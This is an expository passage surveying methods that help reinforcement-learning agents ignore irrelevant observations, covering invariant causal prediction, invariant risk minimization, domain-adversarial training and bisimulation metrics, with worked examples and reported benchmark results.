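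Lyle also suggests returning the largest set with a stable predictor instead of the intersection. This would require interventions only on the variables that are not ancestors. It removes variables only if the set leaves out those to which the predictor gives zero weight. Otherwise the set could include the lamp, since adding it to $A$ and $V$ in the table left the predictor just as stable.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false inclusion, so Zhang and colleagues divide $\alpha$ by the number of variables. With 20 variables and an overall level of 5%, each call to ICP uses a level of 0.25%. At a stricter level, the test rejects fewer subsets, so the intersection of the accepted subsets tends to shrink. For an agent, missing a needed variable is more dangerous than including an unnecessary one, which does no harm while it behaves as it did in training. If the first call returns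 nothing, the search ends before it has found any ancestors.

### An intervention on a variable that does not matter

The first experiment uses three variables with simple linear dynamics:

$$x_1^{t+1} = x_1^t + \epsilon_1^e \qquad x_2^{t+1} = x_2^t + \epsilon_2^e \qquad x_3^{t+1} = x_2^t + \epsilon_3^e$$

The reward is a linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Because $x_3$ is a noisy copy of the previous $x_2$, it correlates with the reward but does not affect it. Zhang and colleagues collected data from three environments with different noise distributions, and linear MISA selected $x_1$ and $x_2$. They then fitted one linear predictor to the selected variables and another to all three, and tested both in new environments that fixed $x_3$ at various values.

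For example, suppose the reward is $x_1 + x_2$ and the second predictor learned $x_1 + 0.9x_2 + 0.1x_3$. Its error is $0.1(x_3 - x_2)$. If $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error in the source environments is about 0.014, which is easy to miss. If a target environment sets $x_3$ to 100 while $x_2$ is 1, the error is 9.9. At $x_3 = 1{,}000$ it is 99.9, and it keeps growing without limit as $x_3$ increases. Changing $x_3$ does not affect the predictor that ignores it.

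The experiment showed the same pattern, with no generalization error for the selected variables and a growing error for the full set. Variable selection makes the weight on $x_3$ exactly zero. With enough data, ordinary regression would also bring it close to zero in a problem this simple, but a weight of 0.001 still produces an error of 1 when $x_3$ is 1,000.

### The cost of testing every subset

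With $p$ variables there are $2^p$ subsets to search, about a million for 20 variables and a billion for 30. Linear MISA has to run this search once for the reward and again for each ancestor. Peters and colleagues describe several ways to shorten it. The search can stop as soon as the empty set passes, or when the subsets that have passed share no variable, but these shortcuts help only when ICP finds no variables, because both conditions guarantee an empty result.

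Researchers who assume that a target has at most $s$ causes can ignore larger subsets. For 30 variables and at most three causes, this leaves 4,526 subsets. They can also pool the data, run a regression that sets many weights to zero, and search only among the variables that remain. With ten variables left, there are 176 subsets of up to three. If this selection keeps all the true causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the overall guarantee weakens from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$. But if a target has more causes than the limit allows, the search never tests the true set and the guarantee no longer applies.

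The method is still unsuitable for camera images. Even a small grey image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values, and a single pixel is not a meaningful causal variable because it may show the pole in one frame and the wall in the next. An agent that receives images has to construct its variables before it can choose which ones to keep.

### One predictor for all environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) replaces the search over subsets with an optimization problem. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, train a feature map $\phi$, which can be a neural network, together with a linear predictor $w$ that takes the features as input. With $R^e$ as the prediction error in environment $e$, the problem is

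$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e\big(w^\top\phi(X^e)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e\big(\bar w^\top\phi(X^e)\big) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Minimizing the sum alone would be pooled training. The constraint also requires that fitting a separate predictor to the same features in any one environment would not improve on $w$. In the table's example, the best weight for predicting the next angle from the lamp alone is 0.80 in the first environment and 0.69 in the second, so no single weight is optimal in both. The best weights on $A$ and $V$ are 1 in both environments.

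Solving the constrained problem exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers add a penalty for violating the constraint and increase the penalty's weight on a schedule during training.

For the linear case, the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires the number of environments to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the feature map. They call this requirement pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a corresponding result for nonlinear feature maps.

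*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) shows that this difficulty arises in linear classification. A feature is environmental if its relation to the label varies between environments. If there are more environments than environmental features, every solution that satisfies the constraint generalizes. With too few environments, a solution can satisfy the constraint, rely on environmental features and have a lower error than the best invariant predictor. Minimizing the error then leads to the wrong solution, even with unlimited data. With 100 environmental features, the guarantee requires 101 environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues consider having that many perhaps unlikely. Success with two environments may therefore depend on test problems in which very little varies.

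Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found further problems with the practical, linear form of IRM. Even on very simple problems modelled on the examples used to motivate IRM, it can miss the invariance it is meant to find and generalize worse than training on the pooled data. It is also extremely sensitive to which data points are sampled. Lyle adds that the method needs extensive tuning to get competitive results.

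Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, apply the same principle to actions. They look for a representation on which a single rule for choosing actions is optimal in all the source environments. This can exclude a rule that works in some environments and fails in others, but not one that relies on a coincidence they all share, such as the coin's fixed place in CoinRun.

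### Separating what environments share from what differs

For images, Zhang and colleagues developed a nonlinear version of MISA, which divides each observation between two encoders. A shared encoder $\phi$ is meant to extract the latent state, and an environment-specific encoder $\psi$ takes in everything else, such as the background. Each encoding has its own dynamics model, shared in the first case and specific to the environment in the second. From the two predicted encodings, a decoder reconstructs the next image. Training minimizes

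$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H\big(C(\phi(x))\big)$$

$J_D$ is the squared error of the reconstructed image, and $J_R$ is the squared error of the reward predicted from the shared encoding and the action. $C$ is a classifier that predicts the environment from the shared encoding, and $H$ is the entropy of its output, which is highest when it assigns every environment the same probability. The factors $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ set the relative weight of the terms.

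In each round, the agent acts in every source environment and stores the resulting experience. The algorithm then updates the environment-specific parts, the shared parts and finally the classifier. The classifier learns to identify the environment from the shared encoder's output, while the encoder learns to remove the information that would identify it. Reconstruction and reward prediction keep the encoder from doing this by discarding all information.

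ICP checks whether the relation between predictors and target is stable across environments and lets the predictors' own distribution vary. The classifier instead penalizes differences in that distribution. In the earlier example, if the angles are normally distributed, a lean of 8 degrees is more than 50 times as likely in the second environment as in the first. The classifier can therefore use the angle to tell the environments apart, so the entropy term trains the encoder to represent the angle less precisely, although the agent needs it to balance the pole. Lyle notes that a related problem arises during reinforcement learning, because the policy may visit different states in different environments, especially early on. A background feature that looks the same in all source environments does not help the classifier, so it can remain in the shared encoding.

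Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three settings from DeepMind Control, a suite of simulated physics tasks, and ran each comparison with ten random seeds. In the first setting, the models predicted what happens next in images of a running cheetah. The researchers used two environments with randomly coloured backgrounds for training and two with new colours for testing. On the new backgrounds, MISA had a lower prediction error than both a model trained on the pooled data and a version of MISA trained with a single background, where the data couldn't show whether the background mattered. An IRM model's error started much higher and fell slowly, and the researchers found the model very hard to tune.

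The second test changed the camera angle. An expert policy with direct access to the cheetah's joint positions and velocities supplied the actions to imitate. The researchers rendered its runs from two angles, trained networks to predict the expert's actions from those images, and tested them from a third angle. All methods overfit to the training angles, and their error on the third angle rose during training, but it rose much more slowly with MISA.

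Only the third test used reinforcement learning to train a policy, and it used state variables instead of images. The agent had to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. The researchers added a spurious variable that copied a true state variable, multiplied by 1 in one source environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the target. They also gave the agent a number identifying the environment and added noise to the true variable but not to the copy. The copy was therefore the more precise guide during training, as long as the agent learned how to rescale it in each source environment. However, the agent had no training data showing how to rescale it in the target environment.

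The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy alongside an estimate of action values and encourages varied actions. MISA had a much smaller gap between source and target performance than SAC trained on the pooled data or SAC with an IRM penalty. Plain SAC failed even when the true variable had no noise. The test used only one misleading copy, so it gives little evidence about settings where many spurious variables change at once.

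### Removing the background while learning from images

Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested the environment classifier in full reinforcement learning from images. Their method, DARL, leaves out the dynamics models and the decoder. It trains an encoder with SAC's value estimate and attaches a classifier that predicts the image's background. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier passes the features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient flowing back to the encoder by $-\lambda$. Each update therefore improves the classifier while making the encoder's features less useful for identifying the background.

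An untrained classifier sends back mostly noise, so $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises towards 1 over the first million steps:

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of the million steps completed. $\lambda$ is already 0.46 after 100,000 steps and 0.99 after 500,000. The extra computation is modest, since a training episode took 23.4 seconds, compared with 20.4 for SAC alone.

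The agents trained on four still backgrounds and were tested on two new ones. Across four DeepMind Control tasks, DARL did better on the new backgrounds than both SAC with randomly cropped images and DrQ, which averages value estimates over altered versions of each image. In some tasks it also got higher rewards on the training backgrounds. In a two-dimensional map of the learned features, SAC's features formed separate clusters for different backgrounds while DARL's overlapped, which explains why the agents behaved differently.

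Li and colleagues then tested the trained agents on moving video backgrounds, although the agents had trained only on still ones. For each agent, they measured how far each background shifted the average features from those in training. In the cheetah task, SAC lost 74.1% of its performance on the background that shifted its features most, and DARL lost 23.5% on the background that shifted its own features most. These two backgrounds may differ because each agent has its own feature space, and the comparison uses three seeds.

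## How does bisimulation decide which differences between observations to ignore?

Bisimulation relies on rewards and dynamics, so a difference in appearance counts only if it affects the rewards the agent can get. Unlike DARL's classifier, it doesn't require labels for the background in each image.

### From groups of states to distances

A bisimulation relation applies the condition for a model-irrelevance abstraction to groups of states. Two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ can share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

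$$R(s_i,a) = R(s_j,a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G \mid s_i,a) = P(G \mid s_j,a)$$

Here $P(G \mid s,a)$ is the total probability that the next state lies in $G$.

The definition refers to the groups it is meant to determine, but with finitely many states, repeated splitting can find them. The procedure first groups the states that earn the same reward for every action. It then splits any group whose members differ in their chance of reaching some group, and repeats this until nothing splits. The falling and rising poles from the MISA example earn the same reward now, so they start in one group, and a later round separates them. Two images of the same cart and pole in front of different walls stay in the same group throughout.

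With exact groups, rewards of 1 and 0.999 separate two states as completely as rewards of 1 and 0. For this reason, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, consider exact grouping impractical in continuous state spaces. A bisimulation metric replaces the groups with a distance. Most deep learning methods start from a version that depends on a policy $\pi$:

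$$d_\pi(s_i,s_j) = |r_i^\pi - r_j^\pi| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid s_i),\, P^\pi(\cdot \mid s_j);\, d_\pi\big)$$

The first term is the difference in expected immediate reward when the agent follows $\pi$. The second uses the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ to compare the distributions over next states. An older version compares the two states action by action and takes the largest difference. It doesn't depend on a policy, but finding that maximum is hard when actions are continuous.

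The Wasserstein distance is the cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability. Suppose one state leads to A or B with probability 0.5 each, and another leads to A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 0.3 from B to A. If A and B are 2 apart, the cost is 0.6. In general,

$$W_1(P,Q;d) = \min\, \mathbb{E}\big[d(X,Y)\big]$$

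where $X$ follows $P$, $Y$ follows $Q$, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing their outcomes.

The Wasserstein distance suits images because it pairs frames. A frame with a white wall is never identical to one with a dark wall, so the two sets of next frames would be completely different under a measure that compared probabilities image by image. The Wasserstein distance can pair each white-wall frame with the dark-wall frame that shows the same cart and pole, and the result then depends only on the distances $d$ assigns to those pairs.

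### Two worked distances

The distance function $d_\pi$ appears on both sides of its equation, so it is a fixed point, meaning that applying the right-hand side to it leaves it unchanged. We can compute it by starting with all distances at 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application shrinks the largest disagreement between any two candidate distance functions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the process converges to a single distance function.

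In the first example, two views show the same latent state, with the same cart and pole in front of a white wall in one and a dark wall in the other. If the policy acts identically in both, the rewards are equal, so the first term is 0. Each next latent state has the same probability from both views, so the outcomes can be paired by latent state. Those pairs are also at distance 0, so the distance between the two views stays at 0 in every round.

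Now take two states that each lead back to themselves, one paying 1 per step and the other 0.8, with a discount of 0.9. The first round gives 0.2, the second $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.38$, and the third 0.542. The limit is

$$d = 0.2 + 0.9\,d \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{0.2}{1-0.9} = 2$$

The states' values are 10 and 8, so the distance here equals the difference in value. In general, the difference in value is at most the distance. Some papers multiply the reward term by $1-\gamma$, which would make the distance here 0.2 instead of 2. This changes the scale of all distances but not their order.

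### Noise that never affects the task

Real backgrounds change over time, and often in predictable ways, like a video playing behind the cart. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, describe such problems with the exogenous block MDP. This is a block MDP whose latent state has two parts, a task state $s$ and noise $\xi$. The noise evolves on its own and does not affect the reward $R(s,a)$:

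$$p(s',\xi' \mid s,\xi,a) = p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

In this model, the exact metric that compares all actions removes the noise completely, so any two observations with the same $s$ are at distance 0. The proof is by induction on the rounds of the calculation. At the start, two such observations are at distance 0. If this holds after some round, it also holds after the next. The two observations earn the same reward for every action, and their next observations can be paired so that both share the same next task state $s'$ while their noise varies separately. Each of these pairs is already at distance 0. The distance between the original two observations therefore stays 0 in every round and in the limit.

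This argument requires only that the noise does not affect the reward or $s'$. It therefore also covers a shadow that follows the cart, although the shadow does not evolve on its own. It does not cover fog that makes the track slippery, because the fog changes how the cart moves. Bisimulation also merges task states if the difference between them never affects the reward.

For the policy-dependent metric, Luo and colleagues also need the policy itself to ignore the noise. An untrained network might push left when the wall is white and right when it is dark. The same cart and pole would then have different futures depending on the wall's color, so the distance between the two views can be positive.

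### Training an encoder to match the distances

No one can compute these distances for every pair of camera images. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead trains an encoder $\phi$ so that the distance between two encodings approximates the bisimulation distance between the observations. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Encode the current observation, take an action, and store the observation, action, reward and next observation in memory.
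2. Draw a batch of stored transitions and shuffle a copy of it, which gives each transition $i$ a random partner $j$.
3. Update the policy with SAC. The error of the value estimate also updates the encoder.
4. Update the encoder so that the distance between the paired encodings moves closer to a target.
5. Update a dynamics model that predicts the next encoding from the current encoding and action.

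With $z = \phi(x)$ for the encoding of observation $x$, the loss in the fourth step is

$$J(\phi) = \Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i,a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

The last two terms make up the target. The update treats the barred encodings in the target as constants, so the encoder cannot lower the loss by changing the target.

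The dynamics model $\hat P$ predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. This is why DBC uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and has a simple formula for normal distributions:

$$W_2^2 = \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|_2^2 + \|\Sigma_i^{1/2} - \Sigma_j^{1/2}\|_F^2$$

Suppose two transitions earned rewards of 1 and 0.8, their predicted next encodings have means 1.5 apart and equal covariances, and the discount is 0.9. The target distance between their current encodings is $0.2 + 0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.55$. If those encodings are 1.0 apart, the squared-error loss is about 0.30, and the update pushes them apart. Two views of the same state have a target distance near 0 once the model predicts the same future for both, so the update pulls their encodings together.

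DBC has no decoder, unlike the nonlinear MISA of Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, so its encoder doesn't have to store details such as clouds that a decoder would need to reconstruct a road scene. The original tests used a highway driving simulator and simulated robots with videos in the background.

Unlike the theory, the loss uses one kind of distance for the encodings and another inside the Wasserstein term, relies on a learned dynamics model, and compares single rewards and actions instead of averages. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that the proofs that a unique metric exists do not cover the mismatched distances or the learned model. Comparing single rewards also introduces an error. If a state gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the rewards from two visits differ by 0.5 on average, although the state's distance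 to itself should be 0.

### What the main variants change

Later methods also train distances between encodings to match a recursive target, but they change the details. Luo and colleagues compiled the choices in this table from the published code, which can differ from the papers. DBC's code, for example, measures distances between encodings with a Huber function, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones.

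| Method | Reward term | Comparison of next states | Distance between encodings | Constraint on encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | Difference of sampled rewards | $W_2$ between predicted normal distributions | Huber | None |
| Normalized DBC | Difference of sampled rewards | Distance between single predictions | Huber | Maximum length |
| MICo | Difference of sampled rewards | Sampled next states, no dynamics model | Angular | None |
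| SimSR | Difference of sampled rewards | Samples from a learned model | Cosine | Length of 1 |
| RAP | Difference adjusted for reward variance | $W_2$ between predicted normal distributions | Angular | None |

*MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) avoids both the dynamics model and the search for the best pairing. Its distance pairs next states at random, so it can be learned directly from sampled transitions. This takes little computation, but a state can then have a positive distance to itself. If a state leads to A or B with equal probability, two independent samples of its next state differ half the time. For the same reason, MICo generally does not give two views of one latent state a distance of 0 unless the policy and the transitions are both deterministic. Castro and colleagues designed a loss to make these self-distances workable with neural networks and reported strong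 results on Atari games.

*SimSR* (Zang, Li and Wang, 2021) aims to reduce the computation, strict assumptions and risk of collapse in earlier methods. It scales every encoding to length 1 and compares only directions, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two encodings). This keeps the encodings from growing without limit, but it also limits the distance between them to 2. The two states in the worked example already need a distance of 2, so matching larger distances would require smaller reward differences or a smaller weight on them.

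RAP (Chen and Pan, 2022) addresses the error from random rewards by removing the part of the difference due to their variance. In the coin-toss example, the average squared difference between two rewards is 0.5. Each reward has a variance of 0.25, so subtracting both variances leaves the correct difference of 0.

The policy similarity metric in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) replaces the reward term with a measure of how similar the behaviour in two states is. The paper combines this metric with contrastive learning, which pulls the encodings of similar states together and pushes others apart. If one environment gives twice as much reward as another for the same task, bisimulation separates their states because the rewards differ, while policy similarity can match them because the best actions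 are the same. However, the method needs good behaviour to compare, which may not be available before the agent has learned the task.

### Encodings that explode or collapse

The recursion settles only if the dynamics model does not stretch distances too much. Suppose the model places the predicted encodings 20% farther apart than the current ones. With a discount of 0.9, each round then multiplies the distance by 1.08, and the encodings drift apart without limit. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this explosion when they trained DBC on cart-pole with sparse rewards. Their normalized version uses the fact that no true bisimulation distance exceeds

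$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 100. The method keeps all encodings and predictions inside a ball of diameter 100, which stabilized training and let the agent reach the maximum return.

Sparse rewards can also cause the opposite failure. The policy-dependent metric is bounded by the reward differences that occur under the current policy:

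$$\max_{i,j} d_\pi(s_i,s_j) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{i,j} |r_i^\pi - r_j^\pi|$$

If the agent has not yet found any reward, the right-hand side is 0 and the metric treats all states as equivalent. An encoder that follows it discards the information the policy needs to find the reward. The older metric that compares all actions avoids this problem because it includes actions that would lead to a reward even if the policy never chooses them.

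Rare rewards have a milder version of the same effect. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that, with deterministic transitions, the average distance between two states equals the average reward difference divided by $1-\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent earns 1 in half of the states it visits and 0 in the rest, the average distance is 50. If it earns 1 in only 1% of them, the average distance is about 2, so the same errors in the learned encodings matter much more.

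One remedy is to add an intrinsic reward for reaching states that the dynamics model predicted badly. This encourages exploration and adds variation that the metric can use to tell states apart. Another is to train a network to infer the agent's action from two successive encodings. This keeps information about whatever the agent can control, while background noise does not help predict the action.

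In the cart-pole test, the agent earned a reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. Plain SAC solved this but failed when the researchers added irrelevant noise variables, while DBC struggled even without the noise. Normalized DBC with intrinsic rewards solved the task in both cases. In mountain car, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, every method without intrinsic rewards failed. Ordinary DBC failed even with them because its encodings were unstable. The agent succeeded only with both normalization and intrinsic rewards, and it learned faster and more steadily when it also had to infer its actions. The researchers had to tune the strength of both remedies by trial and error.

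In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider RAP and other earlier remedies for collapse unstable. They replace the observed rewards in the target with samples from a learned normal distribution whose standard deviation has a lower limit. Even if every true reward is 0, two samples with standard deviation $\sigma$ differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about 0.11 for $\sigma = 0.1$. They prove that sampling rewards this way keeps the metric from shrinking to 0.

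But two samples for the same state also differ, so the guarantee does not ensure that the remaining distances are informative. Useful differences must come from the predictor's means. Liang and colleagues train the predictor on rewards summed over several steps, so it can distinguish a state shortly before a reward from one much earlier.

Without the exploration bonus, the predicted rewards led to better results than the true rewards on most of the three robot manipulation tasks. The full method also rewards the agent for changes in its bisimulation distance from an average state. Its best success rates were 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% at pushing an object back. These experiments used three random seeds per task.

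### Differences the current policy hides

Even with frequent rewards, the metric compares states only under the current policy. Suppose a cart has a brake that works only in some episodes, a dial shows whether it works, and the agent has not yet learned to brake. The agent's rewards then don't depend on the dial, so two states that differ only in the dial are at distance 0. If the encoder drops the dial, the agent cannot learn to brake only when the brake works. DBC also trains the encoder through the value estimate, but that estimate is learned from the same experience, so it may not preserve the dial either.

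The target distances also change whenever the policy does. Zhang and colleagues prove that DBC's metric converges if the policy improves continuously. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong consider this assumption too strong, because the policy acts on the encodings and may stop improving if the encodings are poor.

### Variables that a new reward would need

An encoder that is ideal for one reward can fail when the reward changes. Suppose the track is so long that the cart never reaches its ends, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the pole is upright. The cart's position then does not affect current or future rewards, so bisimulation ignores it. If a new task rewards the agent for balancing the pole near a mark on the left, an agent that keeps the old encoder cannot tell where the cart is.

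Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, criticize bisimulation for this reason and propose to learn without any reward. Their approach maximizes empowerment, which measures how well one can tell the agent's behaviours apart by their results:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{p(z \mid s_0)} I(Z; S^+ \mid s_0)$$

$Z$ is a skill, one of several policies the agent can follow from state $s_0$. $S^+$ is a later state, and $I$ is the information that $S^+$ provides about which skill the agent used. In practice, one network learns to follow the skills and another learns to guess the skill from $s_0$ and $S^+$. Noise that the agent cannot influence doesn't help with the guess, so an encoder that keeps only what the guess requires will drop that noise. The encoder will keep the cart's position, because some skills move the cart left and others move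 it right.

In three simulated environments with added noise, the learned representations were at least about 1,000 times more sensitive to the variables that matter for control than to the noise. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the encoding of later states can preserve every variable relevant to control. The proof assumes that these variables have deterministic dynamics and that, for any two settings of them, some starting point leads to both in the same fixed number of steps. They also show that variables can be lost without such assumptions.

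Empowerment can miss information that matters for reward. For example, a light might show which end of the track currently gives reward. The agent doesn't control the light and the light doesn't affect the cart, so empowerment gives no reason to encode it, even though the agent needs it to choose a direction. The paper's claim of sufficiency therefore covers only rewards that depend on control-relevant variables.

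Bastankhah and colleagues also report that bisimulation is sensitive to noise that is correlated over time, because it relies on a model that predicts future encodings. Such a model can learn to predict a background video, and the encodings may then retain information about the video. This is a weakness of the learned version, since the exact metric removes such noise in an exogenous block MDP.

An earlier method already answers part of the objection about new rewards while keeping the bisimulation recursion. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, replace the reward difference with a difference in what the agent can control:

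$$d(s_i,s_j) = (1-c)\,\|\psi(s_i)-\psi(s_j)\|_1 + c\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a), P(\cdot \mid s_j,a); d\big)\big]$$

The encoder $\psi$ first learns to infer the agent's action from two successive states. By itself, $\psi$ registers a wall next to the agent, which blocks a move, but not one several steps away. The recursion in the bisimulation distance adds more distant obstacles, with less weight the farther away they are. The recursion averages over random actions, so the bisimulation distance does not depend on a particular policy, and the method can learn from random movement without rewards.

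Rudolph and colleagues used the resulting encoder as a starting point for navigation tasks, with five seeds each. Agents learned faster with it than with the alternatives in a small grid world, a maze and a 3D simulation of real buildings. When videos replaced the maze's background, the other methods performed much worse, while the performance of action-based bisimulation changed only slightly. The method's main weakness is its first stage, because if $\psi$ misses a controllable variable, the final representation may miss it too.

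### Bisimulation without rewards in world models

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the encoding of the next observation instead of its pixels. A planner can search for actions whose predicted result is close to the encoding of a goal image. But a static background is easy to predict, so a JEPA can reach a low prediction error by encoding mostly the background. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) adds a bisimulation encoder to counter this. It starts with DINO-WM, a world model that uses features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large image collection. DINOv2 divides each image into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers, which the new encoder reduces to 32.

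Their loss omits the reward term without replacing it. It trains the encodings $w$ and $w'$ of two observations to be $\gamma$ times as far apart as their predicted next encodings. If this relation holds exactly, the only bounded solution is for all distances to be 0, because the largest distance $D$ must satisfy $D \le \gamma D$, which is possible only for $D = 0$. The prediction loss does not prevent this collapse, since a constant encoding is perfectly predictable.

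Toso and colleagues therefore add a regularizer that forces the encodings to vary across a batch of images. Requiring variation in every direction could make the encodings keep the background, which accounts for much of the variation in DINOv2's features. After an initial phase, they exempt the direction with the most variance from this requirement, because in their maze images it mostly reflects the background. So this choice, as well as bisimulation, affects what the encoder ignores.

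The models were trained without background changes and tested on 50 pairs of start and goal positions for each of five visual changes. The table shows the success rate with the original background and its average drop under the changes.

| Task and model | Original background | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, DINO-WM | 0.80 | 21.5% |
| Maze, DINO-WM with domain randomization | 0.82 | 7.8% |
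| Maze, with bisimulation encoder | 0.78 | −3.1% |
| Pushing a block, DINO-WM | 0.48 | 47.6% |
| Pushing a block, with bisimulation encoder | 0.36 | 7.8% |

Unlike the other models, the domain-randomized model had altered backgrounds in 40% of its training data. In the maze, the bisimulation encoder lowered the success rate by only 0.02, or one episode out of 50. In the block-pushing task, with only 1,000 training samples, it lowered the original success rate by a quarter, but under the visual changes it raised the average success rate from 0.25 to about 0.33. The pretrained features were also important. When Toso and colleagues trained the whole visual encoder from scratch in the maze, success fell by 29.4% on average under the changes, more than for DINO-WM without bisimulation.

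## Do learned bisimulation features remove distractions in practice?

An exact bisimulation metric is provably unaffected by irrelevant noise, but DBC and its successors only approximate one, so their encoders may still respond to that noise.

### The first tests of DBC

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on images from nine DeepMind Control tasks, with ten random seeds each. The background was plain, contained coloured circles moving in an easily predicted way, or showed natural video. They compared DBC with SLAC, which learns a dynamics model by reconstructing images, and DeepMDP, which trains an encoder to predict rewards and its own next encoding. They also tested two versions of DBC, one with image reconstruction and one with contrastive learning in place of the bisimulation loss.

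SLAC generally did best on plain backgrounds. When circles appeared, the other methods' returns began to fall while DBC's held steady, and with video DBC did substantially better than the rest. The paper shows these gains as learning curves and gives no average. New policies also learned to stand and to run using a frozen encoder that had been trained on a walking task.

The driving test used CARLA, a simulator with realistic images. A car had 1,000 time steps, or 50 seconds, to drive as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles. Its reward was the distance covered, minus penalties for collisions and steering. The table gives averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps.

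| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven | 123.2 m | 106.7 m | 179.0 m |
| Crash intensity (lower is better) | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering (lower is better) | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

DBC's final performance was 46.8% better than the next best method's, though this result comes from only three seeds. DBC drove 45% farther than SAC, but its crashes were more intense than DeepMDP's.

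These results leave unclear how much the metric helps. Plain SAC did surprisingly well at driving, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on the control tasks, so those tests cannot show whether an ordinary agent needs help with video backgrounds. DBC's encoder also learns from the value estimate and the dynamics model's prediction error, and either could explain part of the gain.

### Five metrics against two simpler methods

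To separate these influences, Luo and colleagues compared DBC, normalized DBC, MICo, SimSR and RAP with two methods that have no metric loss, SAC and DeepMDP. All seven use SAC to learn the policy. DeepMDP adds one loss for predicting the reward and another for predicting the next encoding from the current encoding and action (self-prediction). In the published code, DBC, normalized DBC and RAP also use both losses, and SimSR uses self-prediction.

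The study covers 370 task configurations. In 200, the agent receives the true state variables plus irrelevant random ones, and in another 30, a random matrix mixes the two. The remaining 140 use images, 84 with familiar distractions and 56 with unseen ones. A distraction is familiar if it comes from the same distribution in training and testing.

The main state-based tests used 20 DeepMind Control tasks, with 12 seeds per setting. The irrelevant variables took new random values at every step. The researchers varied their number, from 2 to 128, and how widely they fluctuated. The table shows the published returns with 32 irrelevant variables, averaged over all 20 tasks. The highest possible return is 1,000.

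| Method | Noise with standard deviation 0.2 | Noise with standard deviation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SimSR | 834 | 843 |
| SAC | 683 | 502 |
| DeepMDP | 664 | 506 |
| Normalized DBC | 658 | 642 |
| MICo | 618 | 552 |
| RAP | 572 | 469 |
| DBC | 429 | 304 |

SimSR led by a wide margin, and the stronger noise did not lower its performance. In a cart-pole swing-up task with sparse rewards, SAC's return fell from 824 to 0 under the stronger noise, while SimSR's stayed near 840. But under weak noise, SAC beat the four metric methods other than SimSR on average, and DBC came last at both noise levels.

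The familiar image tests put six kinds of background behind 14 tasks, with five seeds each. The backgrounds filled 92.6% to 99.7% of the pixels. RAP did best on most tasks. On an easy reaching task where RAP excelled, the best method averaged 949 across the six backgrounds, while the average for all seven methods was 337. SAC and DeepMDP again did well, and DBC was again the weakest. Grey video, the usual test for these methods, was not much harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting.

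RAP's lead says little about its metric, because its published settings almost switch the metric off. RAP measures the distance between two encodings $z_1$ and $z_2$ as

$$\frac{\|z_1\|^2 + \|z_2\|^2}{2} + \beta\,\theta(z_1,z_2)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them and $\beta$ is set to $10^{-6}$. Two encodings of length 1 are then at distance 1 if they point the same way and about 1.000003 if they point in opposite directions. The loss can hardly teach the encoder which directions to use for which states. RAP also used longer encodings and a different learning rate from most of its rivals.

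### Backgrounds the agent has not seen

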